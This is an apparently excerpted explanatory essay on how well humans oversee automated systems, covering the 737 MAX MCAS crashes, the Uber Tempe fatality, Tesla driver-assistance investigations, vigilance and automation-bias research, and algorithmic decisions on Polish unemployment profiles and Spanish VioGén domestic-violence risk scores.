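The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too large.

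*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs two 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds, the crew reversed it with switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. It activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully reverse the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

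The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesigned aircraft, lists this reliance on one sensor and MCAS's repeated commands first among the safety issues.

Boeing could justify the design because it had rated an unwanted MCAS command as only a "major" hazard. American regulators require stronger protection against the worse categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately, and be able to override it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the commands continued, pilots would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with the regulator's rules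 and guidance.

Boeing tested the rating with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor fault that might cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and an alert came on for each disagreement. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution alert. No alert indicated that MCAS was acting on a false reading. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had no description of the function they were countering.

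In 1996, a human factors team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already written that the competing alerts accompanying a major failure could make it hard for crews to recognise the failure. French investigators found something similar after an Air France aircraft crashed in the Atlantic in 2009.

Pilots had little time to respond to MCAS, and it could activate again seconds after they countered it. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react in about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS command lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started. He reversed only part of it, and the next command came about five seconds after he let go of the switch. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised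 the assumed response times in the investigation that led to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), according to Business Jet Traveler.

The first fix was an instruction to pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false sensor reading and include an instruction to switch off the stabilizer motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the motor's cutoff switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor was evidently on again, since the pilots made two brief adjustments with it. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

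Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2020 the FAA let it fly again with new software and required simulator training for pilots. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It gives only one command each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always overcome that command by pulling on the control column. Pilots still have to deal with malfunctions, but one faulty sensor can no longer trigger MCAS and leave them to counteract it.

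### Aircraft certification after the crashes

The FAA asked experts from several countries to examine its approval of MCAS. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA did not know enough about the function to assess Boeing's work on it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The review also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

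The NTSB focused on the assumptions made about pilots. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would respond correctly to a failure if, among other conditions, the warnings and controls were designed to minimise errors. But it gave no clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts. In a 2002 joint study, the FAA and the industry had noted that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

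The NTSB recommended that, for all American airliner types and not only the MAX, manufacturers recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It wanted them to consider all the alerts that might accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, write them into its rules, and require displays that help pilots see which action to take first.

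In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individual employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and new airliner types need an alerting system that helps the crew set priorities. Two years later, Congress waived the alerting requirement for MAX versions still awaiting approval, but required Boeing to add another check on the angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings.

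The FAA revised its general rule on system safety in August 2024. The rule still requires that crews get the information they need to correct an unsafe condition, but it gives no figure for how often they may fail to correct it or how long they may take. Aviation therefore still lacks an equivalent of the process industry's one failure in ten or the nuclear industry's 30 minutes.

### Would better operators have coped?

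Some pilots and commentators answered that well-trained crews would have saved both aircraft. The flight before the Lion Air crash supports their view. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault, stick shaker and repeated nose-down commands. The captain noticed that the nose kept going down by itself and switched off the stabilizer motor. He switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. They knew as little about MCAS as the crew that died on the next flight, so people can handle a failure that nobody has described to them.

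Training may also have been deficient. The chairman of the international Joint Authorities Technical Review told a Senate committee in 2019 that the review's work had brought a training challenge to light. The NTSB's chairman stressed in a press release that the agency's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so the report doesn't rule out that other crews would have done better.

But even if most crews would have coped, the design would not have been safe enough. FAA guidance tolerates a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If an unwanted MCAS command occurred as often as the "major" rating allowed, and destroyed the aircraft whenever the crew failed, crews could fail in at most one case in

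$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-9}} = 10{,}000$$

The water company made the same demand of its employee in its safety file. Three crews faced the fault and one landed safely, which is too few cases to estimate a rate. But process engineers normally count on an operator to respond correctly to a well-designed alarm nine times in ten, and a crew that reliable would miss the target by a factor of 1,000. If training made crews fail a tenth as often, they would still miss it by a factor of 100.

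The fault also remained after the successful flight. According to the NTSB's account, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a pressure light. The account mentions no report of the repeated nose-down commands. The aircraft took off again with the sensors still disagreeing. A crew's recovery from a fault prevents later accidents only if the people who could repair it learn what the crew had to overcome.

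At Santiago, the operators' record was much better. About 90 trains a week used the line in 2012, roughly 45 of them towards the city. Drivers must therefore have slowed for the curve about 3,800 times between the line's opening in December 2011 and the accident, and CIAF found no report of an earlier incident there. One failure in about 3,800 attempts is far better than HSE's best figure for responding to an alarm, which is one failure in a hundred. The comparison is loose, because braking for a familiar curve is a routine skill and a single accident gives only a rough rate. Still, at 45 trains a week, even excellent drivers who forgot the curve only once in 3,800 trips would cause a derailment about every year and a half.

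Better training could have prevented some of the harm from the Therac-25. An operator who treated every pause as a possible overdose would have spared the first patient in Tyler the second exposure. But she would have had to stop work and call a physicist for every malfunction, on a machine that could report dozens a day, nearly all harmless. She also could not have prevented the first exposure, which was over before the malfunction message appeared.

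## People asked to watch automated cars

Those who rely on a person to oversee a machine assume that the person will notice when it fails. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the Second World War, and carmakers depend on it when they sell cars that steer themselves and tell drivers to keep watching. Such a driver is on the loop and often has only seconds to notice a failure and take over.

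### How well people watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943. He built a clock whose hand moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped two. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, this happened about 12 times per half-hour, and the watcher had to press a button each time. A session usually lasted two hours.

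Mackworth's volunteers became about 10% less accurate after half an hour, and their accuracy then fell more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Lack of training or motivation can't be the whole explanation, because the radar observers had plenty of both.

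Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025). A warning in an owner's manual to stay alert at all times is the same kind of urging.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many use signal detection theory, which separates how well a watcher can tell signals from non-signals ($d'$) from how much evidence the watcher demands before reporting one ($c$). In the simplest version, the share of signals detected ($H$) and the share of non-signals wrongly reported ($F$) are

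$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$, a watcher detects 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of non-signals. If the watcher becomes more cautious ($c = 0.5$), detection falls to 69% and false alarms to 7%. If the watcher instead becomes worse at telling the two apart ($d' = 1$), detection also falls to 69%, but false alarms rise to 31%.

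In many experiments, people come to detect fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are and become more cautious. But looking away or daydreaming also reduces both, so inattention can be mistaken for caution. The difference matters in a car because a clearer display can help a hesitant driver but not one who isn't looking.

The clock test is only a rough model of driving. Its signals were faint and brief, whereas a truck across the road is large and stays in view. In a driving experiment, de Winter, Stanton and their colleagues found that people using automation responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often failed to react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly. Dangerous failures in a good car are also much rarer than the test's 24 signals an hour, and people generally detect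 rarer signals less reliably.

### Taking over

A driver who notices a failure must still work out what is happening and act. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this step in 1995 with a navigation task. They gave an automated adviser different amounts of control over the decisions, made it fail, and measured how long people then took to decide for themselves. People who understood the situation less well decided more slowly. It helped if people had kept more control, and Endsley and Kiris thought the problem arose mainly because people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

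*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported a later experiment in which 30 participants recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley generalised this problem as the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

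A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they had been looking at a handheld device.

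At 120 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. That takeover time is optimistic for unexpected failures, because in most takeover experiments a warning tells the driver to take over. Without a warning, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. A fast takeover also isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic around the car.

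### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants and aircraft, explained why better automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest.

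People who only monitor a process also lose the skill they would keep up by controlling it by hand, and they lose track of what it has been doing for the past few minutes. They then have to take over when something unusual has happened, which may call for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

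An alarm can relieve the operator of constant watching, but then somebody has to watch for the alarm itself to fail, unless its failure puts the system into a safe state.

Bainbridge did not conclude that companies should give up automation. Airlines pay for regular simulator sessions, where pilots practise handling failures they may never meet in service. Car owners get no comparable training. They can use automated driving for years without practising a takeover, and their ordinary driving skills may get rusty as well.

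### Five seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads with paid, trained operators behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

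| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
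| 1.5 | Classification returns to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around her, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Starts to steer left |
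| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

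Uber deliberately limited the car's emergency braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. If a situation required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the car still could not avoid a crash within those limits after the second had passed, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

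Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time, the car could have lost about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or 8 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up to 20 m/s³, which would have allowed a reduction of about 16 mph in the same 1.2 seconds.

The Volvo also had its own warning and emergency braking systems, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

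### What Uber left to the operator

The operator had a clear view of the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start a response that prevented the crash, even allowing that such a driver might not have looked that far across the road while leaving the bend before the crash site. The task Uber had given its operator was therefore possible at that moment, but Uber had assumed that she would be looking.

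The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it seldom fails. She had driven the route 73 times in automatic mode, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

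The operator chose to watch the video, so complacency does not make it an involuntary lapse like those in Mackworth's experiment. But the relevant question for a safety analysis is whether Uber could have expected operators to make such choices. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy on recordings from its in-car cameras, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Yet it seldom checked recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's.

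Uber had specified responses to some failures and left others to whatever the operator could see through the windscreen:

| Situation | Automatic response | Sign given to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the edge of its mapped area | Slows down if nobody takes over | Alert in advance |
| Sensor or data-recording fault | Automation disengages | Alert at disengagement |
| Software loses track of what an object is | Treats it as a new object | None |
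| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | None unless the software predicts the crossing | None |
| Avoiding a crash requires braking beyond the software's limits | Waits one second, then slows gently if a crash is still unavoidable | Alert only after the second has passed |

Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, so the company knew of the hazard. But it relied on the operator to handle that hazard and gave her no signal when the software was performing poorly. The software reported no fault during the trip.

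About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the automation signalled that it was disengaging. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late for someone who needed three seconds. To be useful, it would have had to sound while the software was still changing the woman's classification. Because objects are hard to classify, alerting that early might have caused many false alarms, and operators who hear many false alarms may stop reacting to them.

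About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and enter the notes. A tablet had made the notes easier to enter, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second operator would probably have noticed a television show playing, but would not have been a fully independent lookout while looking at a laptop.

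When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped holding back the brakes, and changed the software to keep the record of an object's path when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman without help from an operator.

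### Driver assistance for the public

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, and Full Self-Driving also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. Tesla tells the driver to supervise both. Unlike Uber's operators, these drivers get no three-week training course and no supervisor.

The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes of two Autopilot crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In Williston, the car drove into a truck crossing the highway, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. After that crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. At the time, Tesla relied on detecting the force of a hand on the steering wheel, which shows little about where the driver is looking.

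In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. On the same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued and owners could decline or reverse part of it.

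NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars that might run red lights or turn into oncoming traffic, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The 2025 investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable safety risk. In September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation.

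A driver can easily see a red light, but it is harder to know in time that the car will not stop for it. Suppose a car approaches at 72 km/h, or 20 m/s. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², it has to start braking 67 metres before the line. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake gently therefore has 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds, to realise that it won't and hit the brake. The average takeover in the meta-analysis took longer than that. The driver can avoid the problem by braking early every time, but then the car isn't doing much of the driving.

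Automatic braking can also fail by slowing the car for no reason. NHTSA began examining unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed the evaluation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that designers should measure the danger of needless braking before they suppress necessary braking to avoid it, though it does not prove that Uber's harsher false alarms would have been harmless.

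Drivers need to be able to override the software to prevent crashes, but they can also cause crashes by overriding it. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using automated driving assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Federal investigators found that he had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

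### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Some robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the audit the agency opened into how Tesla had certified the vehicle. A passenger in such a car can't take over, so any human help with the driving has to come from outside the car.

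Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help their cars. Usually, the software keeps control of the car and sends the assistant a question and camera pictures when it cannot interpret a scene. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. If the car waits for the answer, the assistant is in the loop for that decision, but nobody watches the car the rest of the time.

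Remote assistance avoids the vigilance problem, since nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. It also gives the assistant time if the car can wait somewhere safe. But the software has to detect that it needs help. In Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified the woman without reporting a fault, so a remote assistant who waited for questions would not have been alerted.

The assistant can also give a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's warning signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant answered no although the signals were on, and the robotaxi drove past the bus. The car had already stopped safely, and the assistant's answer led it to move. A safer design would require stronger evidence to let the car move than to keep it stopped. For example,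 the software could block the car from passing while its cameras still detected a flashing light.

### Rules for handing over control

Regulators have responded by requiring cars that drive themselves part of the time to reach a safe outcome even if the driver never responds. They also require cars that the driver must supervise to check on the driver.

UN Regulation 157 takes the first approach. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions. It applied at first to speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it has to ask the driver to take over and keep driving meanwhile. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after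 the request before beginning the manoeuvre.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The designers therefore have to plan for more than half a kilometre of driving without human help. The car must also respond to an imminent collision by itself, without the ten-second wait. It thus has a planned response to an unresponsive driver. A failure that the car does not detect remains a problem, because it triggers neither the request nor the manoeuvre.

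UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, where the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, for instance by tracking their eyes, and give increasingly urgent warnings if they are not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from misleading drivers about what the system can do.

The first warning must come by the time the driver has looked away for about five seconds. The operator in Tempe looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up five seconds later, so a warning at that limit would have come roughly when she looked up. In the three minutes before the impact, she had looked down 23 times, but only seven of these glances lasted three seconds or more. A monitor that added up the time she spent looking away would have detected her inattention much earlier than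 one that timed each glance separately. Neither kind can detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about something else.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't cite a watchful driver as the reason a car is safe enough to be authorised as self-driving. The car has to meet a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, with nobody monitoring it.

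Some authorised cars will still have a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over after a request. The act requires that the request give the user enough time, and that the car remain safe if the user does not respond. The user is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself before the handover. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

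### Is supervised automation safer than ordinary driving?

The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and it linked the large majority of those deaths directly to human error. A system that prevented many of these crashes could save lives even if its drivers sometimes failed to supervise it. Tesla argues that its systems do this, and publishes figures showing many more miles between crashes with Autopilot than in average American driving.

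Those figures compare different kinds of driving. Suppose that ordinary drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and drive a quarter of their miles on motorways. They will average one crash about every 615,000 miles. Now suppose that an assistance system has no effect on safety, and that 90% of the miles driven with it are on motorways. Drivers using it will average one crash about every 1.5 million miles, so the system will look two and a half times as safe as ordinary driving. Newer cars and different drivers can distort the comparison further.

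The figures also describe the driver and the software together. Each time a driver prevents a crash, the miles count as safe automated miles. That is reasonable for measuring how safe the combination is, but the result may not last when the software improves. In an invented example, a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its alert driver catches 99.9% of them, so a crash occurs once every million miles. An update then reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and catches only 99%, there is still one crash every million miles, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

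Whether drivers relax that much has to be tested, and the answer may differ between systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that studies of Nissan and BMW cars gave little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It has found much clearer benefits from automatic emergency braking, which cut rear-end crashes by about half in its studies. Emergency braking reverses the roles. The person drives, and so stays in practice, while a machine that does not get bored monitors the road and brakes if the person fails to.

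Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat to human driving in the same cities, and found far fewer injury crashes among the driverless cars. This supports the claim that automation can be safer than human driving, but it can't show that a driver's supervision makes a car safe, because Waymo's cars had to handle emergencies without a driver. The case for supervised automation requires comparing similar drivers, cars and roads with the system on and off, which the miles-per-crash figures do not do.

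## People asked to approve benefits, insurance claims and military targets

Clerks, doctors and officers who approve a computer's decisions have one advantage over a driver supervising an automated car. The system shows them each case and usually waits for an answer, while the driver has to spot a rare failure when little is happening. Whether they stop wrong decisions depends mostly on whether they have time to judge each case independently of the machine and actually do so.

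### Following the machine against the evidence

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described a classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge they missed returned to normal after 10 seconds. Each student completed eight flights with 100 such events in total.

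Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, whereas the gauges and the map were always right. The aid was correct for 88 events, missed six and was wrong about six.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
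| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid faced the same events with no prompts. They missed 3% of the events that the aid did not flag, while the students with the aid missed 41%. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error.

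The aided students still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 11.2 more of the 88 ordinary events than the unaided students did, but to about 6.2 fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid therefore did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy would miss this, because that measure counts all mistakes equally.

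On average, the aided students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they were not following it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested four remedies on 144 students who all had the aid. Adding a second person did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Telling students that they must check the aid had no clear effect. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but did not reduce omission errors.

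Pilots have more reason to be careful than students working for course credit, but they made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) described a simulator study in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the display alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

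Automated advice can also mislead doctors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

A related effect, anchoring, can distort the judgement of people who do think about the case. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. People started from a number they knew was irrelevant and adjusted it too little.

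A computed risk score is a much more persuasive starting point than a number from a wheel. Suppose an official would rate a woman's risk at 70 out of 100 without help, but first sees a computed score of 30. If the official moves only halfway from 30 to 70, the final rating is 50. If protection starts at 60, the woman gets none, even though the official considered her case. More time may not solve this problem. It would probably help more for the official to record an estimate before seeing the computed score.

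### What an approval rate can show

Public bodies sometimes publish how often officials depart from a computer's output. These figures are hard to interpret because officials may agree with a system because it is right or because they haven't checked. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that officials mistakenly change, the override rate is

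$$r = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

An official who overrides a system 1% of the time could be catching every error of a system that is wrong 1% of the time, or one error in 20 of a system that is wrong 20% of the time. The share of errors caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. A low override rate is therefore evidence of poor oversight only if the system is known to be wrong considerably more often than officials override it. The same is true for developers who approve an AI agent's permission prompts.

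### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. For example, the clerk had to choose one of 22 options for the person's main obstacle to finding work.

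According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

Poland's labour ministry intended the program to be advisory, and clerks could reject its result. Early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. Nobody published the share of profiles that were wrong, but if it was one in ten, the clerks corrected at most a tenth of the wrong ones. Errors may have been common, since the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80% of job centres thought it should be changed.

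Automation bias may explain only part of this. AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. If a clerk suspects that a profile is wrong but accepts it to avoid trouble, her oversight is nominal because she lacks a motive to correct the profile, not because she is biased towards the machine. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, similarly concluded that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how well frontline staff oversee such a system.

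The override rate also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. They chose which option fitted a person's answer, so they could affect the profile before the program computed it. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person wanted.

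Unemployed people could not challenge the result or find out how the system had reached it, so the result usually stood if the clerk accepted it without comment. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Predicting domestic violence in Spain

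Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews her and answers a standard set of questions, and the software computes a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low.

Officers seldom change the risk level that the system computes. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024. The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated as low risk after she reported her husband to the police in 2022. He killed her seven weeks later.

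The New York Times also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. This does not mean that the ratings were worthless, because about 83% of women in active cases were in those two categories. If the same proportion applied when the killings took place, a woman in the lower categories was roughly a quarter as likely to be killed as a woman in the higher ones:

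$$\frac{55/98}{0.83} \div \frac{43/98}{0.17} \approx 0.26$$

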